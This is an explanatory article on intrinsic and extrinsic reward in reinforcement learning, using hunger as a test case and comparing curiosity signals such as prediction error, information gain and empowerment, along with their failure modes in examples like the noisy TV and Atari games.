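# Intrinsic rewards without external reward, and when hunger makes exploration rational

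## External reward, intrinsic reward and where hunger fits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that bring it the most reward. The reward is just a number, and in most applications an engineer decides what earns it, such as winning a game of backgammon or giving the right answer to a maths problem. This is called external (or extrinsic) reward. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built agents that earn intrinsic reward, often called artificial curiosity, for meeting something new, being surprised or learning, whether or not this helps with any task. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 papers were among the first to describe a reinforcement learning agent with this kind of reward, as Barto recounts in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012).

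Hunger doesn't fit well as either an external or an intrinsic reward. It arises inside the body, but the body can't relieve it for long without food, which the animal has to find. This makes hunger a useful case for asking whether an agent could be motivated by curiosity alone, without external reward. It also helps us ask when a need makes exploration rational, including for an agent whose total reward will be negative whatever it does.

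### How a reinforcement learning agent works

Learning goes in steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment answers with a reward and a new state. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy. A good policy doesn't chase the largest next reward. It aims for the largest return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

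G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much.

An agent starts each episode in a hall with two doors. The left door opens on a cupboard containing a biscuit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The right door opens on a bare passage, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a pantry, which gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going left gives a return of 1 and going right gives 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there on, so the passage has a value of 4 although entering it gives no reward. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect after taking a particular action in a state, so Q(hall, left) is 1 and Q(hall, right) is 3.6. An agent with the correct Q-values only has to take the action with the highest one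 in each state.

But the agent starts without accurate estimates. Suppose all its estimates begin at zero, it always takes the action with the highest estimate, and a coin toss sends it left the first time. It gets the biscuit, so its estimate for the left door rises while its estimate for the right door stays at zero. From then on it always goes left. Because it never tries the right door, it never corrects its estimate for that door.

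One trip might not be enough, either. Q-learning, a common method, moves the estimate for an action towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next state. On the first trip the agent still rates the passage at zero, so its estimate for the right door doesn't move. Reaching the pantry then raises the agent's estimate for the passage, and on a second trip the estimate for the door rises towards 0.9 × 4.

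So an agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows. The crudest way is to act at random one time in ten. In the hall, this sends the agent right in about one episode out of twenty, which is often enough. If the pantry lay behind ten such unpromising choices in a row, the agent would make them all in only about one episode out of ten trillion. Much of the practical interest in curiosity comes from problems like this, where external reward is so rare that an agent exploring at random will almost never find it.

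Much of language model training follows the same loop. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the expected return without discounting is the probability of a correct answer. Discounting makes the return higher when the model reaches the correct answer in fewer tokens.

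### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

Writers on motivation use "intrinsic" to describe at least three things: a reward signal that comes from inside the agent, an activity done for its own sake, and a reward with no direct link to the task. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

The easiest way to state the distinction between external and intrinsic reward is by location. *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas*, a 2022 paper on simulated groups of agents, says that external reward drives extrinsically motivated behaviour and internal reward drives intrinsically motivated behaviour. But in an animal every reward signal comes from inside. A biscuit affects what the animal learns only because a nervous system turns its taste into a signal. Barto therefore splits the environment of the standard loop into the world outside the organism and an internal environment,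 which consists of the rest of the body and brain and contains the "critic" that issues the reward signal. A pat on the head triggers the critic from outside, water triggers it in combination with thirst, and recalling a memory can trigger it without any outside stimulus.

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004) remark in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that in all of these cases the critic is in the animal's head. Barto and Şimşek conclude in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* that, on this view, all reward is intrinsic. The word "intrinsic" then can't distinguish one kind of reward from another.

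Barto considers and rejects distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic rewards by what triggers the signal rather than by where it arises. Even a plainly extrinsic reward depends on internal state, since thirst changes how rewarding water is. Curiosity, which is intrinsic, mostly needs something external to be curious about.

The standard reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, seems to take the opposite view. It always treats the computation of reward as external to the agent, because reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's "ability to change arbitrarily". *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a 2025 blog post, quotes this passage and objects to it. The post argues that no animal receives rewards ready-made from the world. The brain gets electrical spikes from other neurons and has to infer both what is out there and whether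 something good has happened. On that view, the reward mechanism belongs in the agent.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Barto is an author on both sides, which hints at this. The textbook's "agent" is only the component that learns from reward, not a whole animal or robot, so a signal can come from inside the animal and still be external to the agent. Anything the learner can't set at will counts as outside it. If the agent in the hall could set its own reward, it would give itself a 4 and never open a door, which is a good reason to keep the convention. But the convention doesn't help distinguish curiosity from payment, because a curiosity bonus also comes from outside the learner in this sense.

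Psychologists call behavior intrinsically motivated when it is done for its own sake, and Chentanez and colleagues start from this definition. The usual illustration, repeated in the 2023 survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, is two students with the same mathematics homework, one doing it out of interest and the other for the grade. The distinction works for people, who can often say why they are doing something, but much less well for programs. A reinforcement learning agent does everything for the sake of its return alone, so an agent that earns game points pursues them just as much "for their own sake" as a curious agent pursues surprises.

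The remaining meaning, the link to the task, seems to be the most useful one for machines. Barto and Şimşek call a reward extrinsic when it comes from a function specific to one problem, such as playing backgammon or dispatching elevators. They call it intrinsic when the function is meant to help the agent learn a wide class of problems. The 2023 survey gives a stricter definition, in which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. By that test, a surprise counts the same whether it is pleasant or dangerous. The advantage of looking at the link to the task is that anyone can read the reward function and check whether it refers to success at a particular task.

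Not everyone observes this distinction. Ayoub and colleagues contrast the "environment" reward for a correct answer with an "intrinsic" reward for laying the answer out properly. It makes more sense to count the layout reward as external, because it rewards another outcome that an engineer specified and has nothing to do with novelty or learning.

### Why hunger is hard to place

Whether hunger counts as intrinsic or extrinsic depends on the test. Hunger is internal, but so is every other reward, so location doesn't separate the two kinds. Hunger looks intrinsic if the test is whether anyone set the task, because no engineer or teacher has to specify it. It also goes with the animal into every environment, which is close to what Barto and Şimşek mean by problem-independent. It looks extrinsic if the test is whether the meaning of the stimulus matters, because only food satisfies it.

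Researchers who classify hunger as one or the other mostly call it extrinsic. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a 2015 experiment with human adults, names food and the avoidance of pain as typical extrinsic outcomes. The 2023 survey says that extrinsic motivation assumes an "expert or need" that supervises learning, so hunger would fill the same role as a teacher. Baldassarre draws the distinction most explicitly, in definitions quoted in *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*. Extrinsic motivations depend on the levels of homeostatic needs detected in the body (those involved in keeping things like blood sugar and temperature within bounds), and intrinsic motivations depend on the levels of skill and knowledge detected in the brain. Both are detected inside the organism, so the distinction rests on what is measured, and hunger is clearly extrinsic. The same article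 criticizes these definitions for leaving no explicit role for appraising the environment. This is a fair point about hunger in particular, because how badly an animal needs food is separate from how likely it is to find any.

Hunger also changes what other things are worth. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats that trained hungry ran faster than rats that trained well fed. When Mollenauer took rats that had trained hungry and tested them fed, they slowed down at once, without first having to learn that the food was now less rewarding, even though the alley and the food had not changed. A designer who wants to reproduce this has to include the level of hunger in the state, along with the agent's position and what it can see, so that the same food can earn different rewards depending on hunger.

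### Hull, Harlow and Berlyne

Clark Hull's drive theory, from the 1940s and early 1950s, traced all behaviour to primary drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. A drive grows as the body moves away from the condition it requires, and it pushes the animal to act. Whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward, so the animal learns to repeat the behaviour that reduced it. Hull added that anything that regularly comes before this relief becomes rewarding too, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. If that's right, curiosity derives from needs such as hunger, and animals like exploring because it has led to food.

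*On what motivates us*, a 2022 review, singles out two cases that external reward does not easily explain. Nissen found that hungry rats would endure painful electric shocks to explore a new place. Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work on a puzzle with no biological reason to do so and no outside reward. In a 1950 study by Harlow and colleagues, monkeys spent many hours on a complicated mechanical latch and learned to open it without error, though opening it never brought them food or water.

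The monkeys are better evidence against Hull than the rats are. A defender of Hull could say that a hungry rat crossing an electrified grid into unfamiliar territory might be looking for food, but it's much harder to say that about a monkey working a latch for the hundredth time.

Daniel Berlyne argued that exploration doesn't derive from hunger, thirst or the other primary drives. One of his reasons was that it appears so soon after birth that an infant has had little chance to learn that exploring leads to food. Barto gives a related argument alongside Berlyne's. A secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward follows it at least some of the time, but the chance to explore keeps motivating animals even when no primary reward follows.

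The simplest way to repair Hull's theory was to add more drives, and Harlow and colleagues proposed a "manipulation drive". Robert White objected in 1959 that this would change the idea of a drive beyond recognition. Manipulation does not correct a shortage in any tissue of the body. Eating clearly ends hunger, whereas interest in a puzzle fades gradually. Worse, an exploring animal often seeks out novelty, which raises its supposed drive when the theory requires the animal to lower it. White preferred to speak of an urge towards competence, which occupies an animal's spare time between urgent bodily needs.

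Everyone in the dispute agreed that exploring helps animals survive and find food. They disagreed about whether each animal learns to value exploration during its life, as Hull's theory required, or values it innately. Berlyne's side won that argument, but curiosity could still have evolved because animals that explored ate better. For this reason, Barto places intrinsic and extrinsic reward on a continuum according to how directly they serve survival.

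For agents that people design, it is more convenient to give hunger its own category. External reward is then given for success at a task or outcome that someone has specified. Intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own experience, predictions, learning or influence, not on task success. Need-based reward, which covers hunger, is given for relieving an internal deficit. Like intrinsic reward, it arises from the agent's own condition, but like external reward, it requires one particular thing from the world.

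### Two agents at one door

The hall now has a third door that neither of two agents has opened. Both agents open it, though one is curious and earns reward for whatever it failed to predict, while the other is hungry and earns reward only for food.

The curious agent opens the door because novelty is itself the reward, which makes its behaviour curiosity-driven exploration. The hungry agent is engaged in instrumental exploration, because it opens the door for information that might help it get something else. The agent that acts at random one time in ten is doing neither, since it has no reason for exploring. Someone watching from the hall would see no difference between the curious agent and the hungry one.

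Suppose the door leads to a storeroom full of old tools, with no food and no other way out. The hungry agent's estimate for the door falls to zero and it looks elsewhere. The first visit helped by leaving one door fewer to try, but a second couldn't change what the agent does next, unless food might turn up there later. The lack of food doesn't matter to the curious agent, which keeps coming back until the tools no longer surprise it. Chentanez and colleagues built a similar agent, whose reward for a striking event, such as a light coming on, was proportional to its error in predicting that event. As its predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent got "bored", in their words, and moved on to something else. The reward returned when the agent met the same event in an unfamiliar situation.

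If the hungry agent and the curious agent both know in advance that there is no food behind the door, only the curious one opens it. If there is a well-stocked pantry behind it, the hungry agent returns whenever it needs to eat, while the curious agent loses interest once it can predict what is on the shelves. A first visit is therefore poor evidence of why an agent explores, and a second visit is much better evidence. The evidence from Nissen's rats has the same weakness as a first visit.

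Unlike this agent, people can stay curious about things that no longer surprise them. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* points out that the night sky is about as predictable as anything people ever see, yet astronomers have studied it for millennia because they wanted to explain it. A person might well go back to the storeroom to ask why anyone would keep so many tools there, but an agent rewarded only for surprise would not.

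### What "replace" could mean

Whether intrinsic reward can replace external reward is really three questions, and the answers may well differ.

1. **Can it produce competence?** The curious agent has opened every door in the house and may know the place better than the hungry one, which stopped at the first pantry. To find out, one would train an agent without any task reward, and then see what it can do or how fast it picks up a task that someone gives it.
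2. **Can it produce the behaviour someone wants?** The curious agent may know exactly where the biscuits are, and still nothing in its reward moves it to fetch one on request. Even as a supplement, intrinsic reward can get in the way. Barto and Şimşek warn that it effectively redefines the problem, so an agent may pursue its intrinsic goals at the expense of the task. They suggest letting the intrinsic reward fade, or keeping it to an early developmental phase. Either way, external reward has the last word.
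3. **Should anyone build agents that way?** An agent could be highly competent with no external reward at all, and that might be the very thing that makes it a bad idea. The answer depends on what such an agent would do with its skills when nobody has given it a task, and on whether people could still correct it.

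## How curiosity signals are computed and where each one fails

The curious agent in the house was rewarded for whatever it failed to predict, but there are other ways to measure curiosity. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts the common ones by what the agent has to calculate: how well it predicts, how often it has visited different states, or how its choices relate to their outcomes. In the house, agents that follow different signals open different doors, and some stop at the first flickering screen they find.

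Engineers usually add a curiosity reward to the external reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) writes the sum as r = rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ is the external reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts. An agent without external reward has only rⁱ, so its behavior depends on how the designer defines that term.

### Visit counts

The simplest signal is a reward of 1/√N on the agent's Nth visit to a state, so the first visit to the storeroom gives 1, the fourth gives 1/2 and the hundredth gives 1/10. A similar signal, usually called novelty, is −log of the share of all visits that went to that state. Both lead the agent to the states it has visited least.

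Counting visits works in a house with a dozen rooms, but it fails for an agent with a camera, because hardly any two images are identical and nearly every count stays at 1. Bellemare and colleagues proposed a workaround in 2016, which *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) analyses. The agent trains a model to predict its observations and measures how much the predicted probability of an observation rises after it occurs once more. If the probability rises from ρ to ρ′, the "pseudo-count" is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). A rise from 0.25 to 0.4 gives a count of 1, as expected for a new observation, while a rise to only 0.251 gives about 187, as expected for a familiar one.

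A count-based reward falls at the same rate whether or not the agent has anything left to learn in that state. It also fails with noise. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out that noisy places reliably produce novelty as well as surprise, since a screen of static shows the agent a new picture every time.

### Prediction error and the noisy TV

Many curious agents have a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action. Schmidhuber's first 1991 proposal pays the agent the size of the model's mistake:

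rⁱ = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖

If the model gives probabilities instead of a single guess, the usual reward is surprise, measured in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened.

If an agent thinks a passage is equally likely to lead to any of eight rooms, its first trip earns a reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the passage always leads to the same room, the reward for later trips soon falls to almost nothing.

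If there is a fair coin in the hall, each toss gives the agent a reward of 1 bit, because heads and tails each have probability 1/2. The thousandth toss still gives 1 bit, even if the agent has nothing left to learn about the coin. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward from an endless run of tosses is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 bits, more than the agent would get from three unexplored passages.

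In the noisy TV problem, a screen of a thousand random black and white dots gives a reward of a thousand bits per frame, because each dot is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Hou and colleagues distinguish a television that is already on from one the agent can switch on. *CIG* (2026) includes the second kind in its test environments, where one action refreshes part of the image with random content. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears. An agent that maximises prediction error can repeat that action forever and never explore anything else.

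A popular remedy is to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. The agent trains another model to infer each action from the states before and after it, and measures prediction error only on the features that this model uses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) counts this among the "easy workarounds". It works for a television that plays by itself. But if the agent holds the remote control, a change of picture is good evidence of which button it pressed, so the features may well include the picture. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) warns that agents with such features can still get stuck.

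### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's other 1991 proposal pays for improvement:

rⁱ = error before the update − error after the update

In principle, noise then earns no reward, because no amount of practice makes the model better at predicting it. But this depends on how the agent measures improvement. The method that takes the least computation is to update the model on what has just happened and compare its error on that same event before and after the update. Suppose the model estimates the chance that a coin lands heads, starting at 0.5, and each toss moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). If the first toss is heads, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent earns 0.05. If the next is tails, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495, and the agent earns 0.055.

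None of this is progress, since the estimate only moves toward the result of the last toss. In this simple model the reward is always a tenth of the prediction error, so an agent that has learned everything else will go back to the coin. Making the learning steps smaller over time reduces the problem.

Bhaskara and Wang instead solve this by training a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain once the model has finished learning. The agent's reward is the current error minus that estimate. This is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the coin and the full current error for the passage, where no error will remain. The two 1991 rewards then look like cruder estimates of the same quantity. Raw prediction error sets the remaining error to zero, and one-step improvement sets it to the error left right after the update.

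The critic can become useful early, because learning how hard something is to predict is easier than learning to predict it. In a small grid world where some transitions were random and others learnable, agents with a critic built more accurate models, and built them faster, than agents that followed prediction error or visit counts. But the critic can't distinguish noise from something the model is too weak to learn, so the agent ignores both. Bhaskara and Wang consider that an efficient use of a limited model, but it also limits what the agent will attempt.

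To make the comparison fair, Hou and colleagues test the model on observations it hasn't trained on yet. An extra network estimates the average error of the model's previous version, and the agent's reward is that estimate minus the current version's error. They prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

Even when the model's improvement is measured well, a subject that takes long practice before the model improves at all gives no reward until then, so at first it looks just like noise.

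### Information gain

An agent can also keep explicit beliefs about how the world works and earn reward for how far an observation shifts them. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over all the possibilities that the agent considers:

rⁱ = Σ new belief × log₂(new belief / old belief)

If the agent knows that the coin is fair, its belief in that possibility is 1 both before and after the toss. Since log₂ 1 = 0, the reward for every toss is zero, and the noisy TV no longer attracts the agent.

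Suppose instead that the coin is either fair or has two heads, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Tails would prove the coin fair, an information gain of 1 bit. Heads would raise the agent's belief in the two-headed coin from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits. Heads has probability 3/4, so the expected gain is 3/4 × 0.08 + 1/4 × 1, or about 0.31 bits. The expected surprise of the same toss is 0.81 bits. The other 0.5 bits are noise that no learning could remove, but an agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded for them too. Over any number of tosses, the expected total information gain can't exceed the agent's initial 1 bit of uncertainty, whereas the total surprise from a fair coin grows without limit.

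Whether the noisy TV problem returns depends on what the agent's beliefs are about. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. If the agent's beliefs concern how each throw landed, then looking at the die removes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of uncertainty after every throw. The noisy TV problem returns because the agent keeps learning new facts without learning anything about dice. A designer therefore has to decide which facts are worth learning, and would usually choose lasting rules over passing events.

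An agent also usually doesn't know in advance which of its observations are noise. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) imagine a person who watches static indefinitely because it might contain hidden messages. A learner that considers enough possible messages could take a very long time to rule them all out.

The other drawback is the amount of computation required, since an agent can maintain exact beliefs over every way the world might work only in small problems. A common approximation trains several models on the same data and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. On pure noise, the predictions should all converge to the same average, so the reward should disappear, but the agent has to train and run every model.

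### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. In a state s it is the largest possible mutual information between the action A and the next state S′:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

H stands for entropy, which is average surprise, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a room with four doors to four different places, an agent that knows where each door leads can reliably reach any of the four, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every door led to a random place, the outcomes would be just as varied, but the choice of door would make no difference and empowerment would be zero. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore gets no reward from static that it can only watch.

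Empowerment can keep an agent playing with a toy forever. A dial with sixteen settings, for example, gives 4 bits at every step. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy" and compares it to people getting hooked on computer games. One-step empowerment also misses effects that depend on a combination of actions. In one of Belikov's examples, an agent makes two choices, and a signal appears at the end only if they differ. If the agent doesn't remember its first choice, neither choice has any effect on its own, so its measured empowerment is zero at both steps. But the two choices together completely control the signal and are worth 1 bit.

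Belikov doubts that any change to the agent would stop it from camping, and proposes scarcity instead. Every action would use energy, and low energy would make the agent's movements unreliable. That would lower its empowerment, so it would have to leave the toy and find food. Hunger would then shape the agent's behaviour without a separate reward for eating. Belikov suggests this as an experiment and doesn't report results.

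### The maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions and varied states. Moreno-Bote and colleagues, who propose it as a candidate for the top-level objective of animal behaviour, define the value of a state as

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [H(action | sₜ) + α H(next state | sₜ, aₜ)]

At each step, the agent gets more reward for an action that its own policy made unlikely and, if α is positive, for a next state that was hard to predict. The action reward is zero in a corridor with only one way forward and 2 bits in a room where the agent picks evenly among four doors. Because the total includes future rewards, the agent will act predictably for a while if that keeps more options open later, such as by walking straight to food when it has to. It also avoids death, which would leave it only one "action".

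Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a failure they call the "grand roulette", in which a gambler who followed the principle would never leave a wheel with a vast number of possible bets. Setting α to zero removes the reward for random outcomes but not for varied bets. A negative α penalises unpredictable outcomes, which makes the principle approximate empowerment.

A fair coin shows clearly how the signals differ. The table gives each signal's reward for watching one more toss when the agent already knows the coin is fair.

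| Signal | Reward for one more toss |
|---|---|
| Visit counts | 1/√N for that face, shrinking slowly |
| Prediction error, as surprise | 1 bit, forever |
| Learning progress | Zero on average, if the agent tests its model on fresh tosses |
| Information gain about the coin | Zero |
| Information gain about how each toss lands | 1 bit, forever |
| Empowerment | Zero, if the agent can only watch |
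| Maximum occupancy, α = 1 | 1 bit, plus the entropy of the agent's own actions |

### An alarm that a curious agent won't check

Better engineering might fix many of these failures, so Viteri and colleagues leave learning aside and ask whether an agent that maximises its intrinsic reward perfectly gets the best information available. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never.

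The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. If the agent chooses "inspect", the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, along with a random colour, and then goes blank. If it chooses "play", the display first shows a random digit and colour. It then stays on, and each button press produces a digit that depends on the button and a random colour. The agent knows these rules in advance, so it has nothing to learn from the display in this mode. In both modes, the agent will notice the alarm if it rings. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the alarm will ever ring and that, if it does, each possible delay is half as likely as the one before.

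To compare the two choices, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the history that one policy collects could stand in for the history that another would have collected. The test is like giving one agent's records to a forger who knows the machine's rules but not when, or whether, the alarm will ring. The forger may wait as long as necessary for more records, but the forgery has to work in every possible world. Given the records of an agent that inspected, the forger can produce a convincing history of an agent that played by copying the alarm observations and tossing coins to make up the display's random output. The forger can't do the reverse, because if the player has heard only silence so far, its records fit an alarm that will ring later just as well as one that never will. The forger can only guess what inspection would have shown, and will be wrong half the time. By this standard, inspecting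 is strictly better than playing.

Several curiosity signals choose play anyway:

- **Surprise.** The opening move pays 2 bits either way, because the true answer and its colour are exactly as hard to predict as a random digit and its colour. After that the player earns 1 bit from the colour at every display step, and the inspector earns nothing from a blank screen. Every policy that maximises discounted surprise plays, whatever the discount factor.
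- **Visit counts.** The inspector sees almost nothing but blanks, whose count climbs quickly. The player spreads its observations over more kinds of output, so each count stays lower. With the pseudo-count bonus, every best policy over 64 or more steps plays.
- **Empowerment.** The player can choose the next digit, which is worth 1 bit at every display step. The inspector has given up that control.

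The maximum occupancy principle fails in a separate example. One action reveals an unknown bit, and the other leads at random to one of two uninformative states. The agent has no later chance to learn the bit. In any given world, reading the bit has one possible result, while the other action has two equally likely results. With α = 1, the principle makes all three results equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time.

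All of these rewards increase with variety in what the agent sees or does, but that variety can come from a process the agent already understands. Information gain rewards changes in belief, and every policy that maximises it inspects the alarm, for any discount factor below 1. Three other measures of how much beliefs change give the same result.

Information gain and the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities rank the options differently in another example, which has four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. The total absolute change is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second, because each of the three steps adds 1. An agent rewarded for total change can therefore get more reward by learning less in more steps.

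Viteri and colleagues also prove that belief-based rewards work under certain conditions. The number of possible worlds must be finite, and the agent must initially give each one a nonzero probability. The total undiscounted reward must equal the change in a single strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs, as it does for information gain and for the squared change in probabilities. Under these conditions, a policy that collects strictly better information always earns more reward. If some policy can collect all the information that any policy could, only policies that do so earn the maximum.

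The alarm example shows why the guarantee needs further assumptions when there are infinitely many worlds. Without discounting, every policy in that example earns exactly 2 bits of information in total, because a player who listens forever also resolves the question on average. An agent that doesn't discount therefore has no reason to prefer inspecting.

The alarm result is weaker than it sounds. With these starting beliefs, a player who has listened through ten silent alarm steps puts the chance that the alarm will ever ring at about one in a thousand, so by playing it mostly loses time. Losing the unread bit and the fourth bit is more serious, because the agent never gets them back. These are proofs about perfect maximisers in tiny worlds that Viteri and colleagues built to expose the problem, so we can't infer from them how often a trained agent would face such a choice. They do show that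 more computing power or better training wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, because the fault is in the reward.

### Six rewards in the same mazes

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of signal matters in less contrived environments. They generated mazes of 100 states, with rooms joined by corridors. Some rooms were "sinks", with many one-way routes in, "sources", with many one-way routes out, or "stochastic", where actions often had random results. The agents started without a map and took 2,000 steps, estimating the transition probabilities as they went and using those estimates to plan.

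Each agent followed one of six rewards: novelty, surprise, information gain, empowerment, the maximum occupancy principle, or successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration (SPIE), which favours states that are hard to reach from anywhere except the current one. Gruaz and colleagues scored exploration by how many states the agent had found, how accurate its map was, and how evenly it spread its visits.

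No reward did best in every maze. Across another 135 kinds of maze, information gain did best on average at finding states and building an accurate map, and novelty did best at spreading visits evenly. Novelty and SPIE were among the best at finding and mapping states when the states lay in a straight line, but among the worst when the maze branched like a tree, because an agent drawn to rarely visited places can pass through a junction without trying all its exits. When many routes led into a sink, trying every action became a handicap because it kept sending the agent back to where it started.

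The failures from the coin example appeared here too. Once they had learned enough, agents that followed surprise spent much of their time in the stochastic room. Agents that followed information gain ran out of things to learn, and their behaviour became more random. Agents that followed empowerment did badly throughout. In an unexplored state, such an agent doesn't know where its actions lead, so it estimates its empowerment there as zero and stays in places it already knows. When Gruaz and colleagues gave this agent a correct map, it went to the source room, which has the most exits. Empowerment can therefore be useful, but the agent first needs some other reason to explore so that it can find out where it has control.

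Two signals can also look alike and still lead to different behaviour. When Gruaz and colleagues computed all six rewards for an agent that moved at random, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. The difference mattered only when agents acted on them, because by the end surprise still rewarded randomness and information gain didn't.

An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* suggests that a separate novelty term is redundant as long as learning progress continues. The maze results are compatible with this, because novelty still rewarded the agent for checking every room after it had stopped learning. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also found that information gain produced more thorough exploration than novelty, both in small worlds with an explicit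 table of transitions and in tests with Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural world model. The ranking may still change for more limited learners. The maze agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently, and Gruaz and colleagues tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each reward, measure and type of maze.

Finally, Gruaz and colleagues hid an external reward in the mazes. Agents that had followed information gain reached it fastest if it was there from the start, or if it appeared late and they were told where it was. If it appeared late and unannounced, agents that had followed novelty did best, because they were still visiting every room.

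"Maximise curiosity" can therefore mean visiting everywhere, mapping everything, keeping control or staying unpredictable, and an agent can do some of these perfectly while missing information it could easily have gathered. A designer who removes external reward still has to choose among these goals, and the right choice depends on what the agent will later have to do. The choice thus brings back some knowledge of the task, even though the reward function doesn't explicitly include it.

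## What agents learn from curiosity alone

Prediction error can be a misleading reward, but it is simple to compute and to run on many machines at once. That made it a natural choice for the first large test of whether curiosity alone can produce competence. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used it to train agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides, a juggling task, a robot "ant" with eight joints, and two versions of a maze. Prediction error was the only reward except in the mazes, where agents also earned a reward for reaching a goal.

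### Playing without a score

At each step, a network predicted the result of the agent's action, and the agent's reward was the squared error of that prediction. Burda and colleagues recorded the game score but didn't use it in training, so they could later check whether an agent trained without the score had earned any points.

The network can predict the next screen itself or some shorter description of it. Burda and colleagues compared four options:

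- **Raw pixels.** The network predicts the whole picture. This worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details made up most of the error.
- **Random features.** The picture first passes through a neural network whose weights are random and never change. This worked surprisingly well.
- **Compressed pictures.** A network learns to shrink the picture and rebuild it. The results were decent but somewhat unstable.
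- **Inverse features.** These keep mainly what the agent can affect, as in the "easy workaround" for noise described earlier.

Random features have the advantage of staying fixed while the agent learns. If the features describing the screen changed, the reward for the same event would change too, for reasons unrelated to novelty. Burda and colleagues also suspect that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of the important information.

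Agents with inverse features scored higher than an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Random play is a low bar, but in some games the curious agents' scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score.

| Environment | What the curious agents did |
|---|---|
| Breakout | Kept the ball in play and broke bricks, so the score rose |
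| Super Mario Bros. | Found 11 levels and some secret rooms, and defeated bosses |
| Pong against the computer | Played longer and longer rallies, while the score levelled off |
| Pong, playing both sides | Played rallies so long that the game software malfunctioned |
| Juggling | Learned to intercept and hit two balls |
| Robot ant | Developed something like a walk |
| Atlantis, Ice Hockey | Did badly, in a group of games where curiosity can score below random play |

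The Mario result depended on how many copies of the game the agents played at once. After the same number of training updates, agents that learned from 2,048 copies got much further than agents that learned from 128.

Burda and colleagues also used Mario to test whether skills carried over to new levels. They trained agents on the first level and moved them to another, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. On the second level, which looks much like the first, earlier training helped agents with either random or inverse features. On a level set at night, with different colours, it helped only the agents with inverse features. This is a small test, but it suggests that random features work well partly because the agents stay in the environment where they trained.

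### Why surprise so often led to points

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and the next bounce harder to predict, so a surprise-seeking agent has a reason to keep hitting bricks, which also earns points. When the agent runs out of lives, the wall returns to its original state, which the agent has seen many times, so dying offers little surprise. The same is true in Mario, where new scenery lies further on and death sends the player back.

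Burda and colleagues credit game designers for the progress that curious agents make in games. A good designer rewards players for improving by showing them something new, so an agent that looks for new things also gets better at the game. Few environments outside games are designed this carefully.

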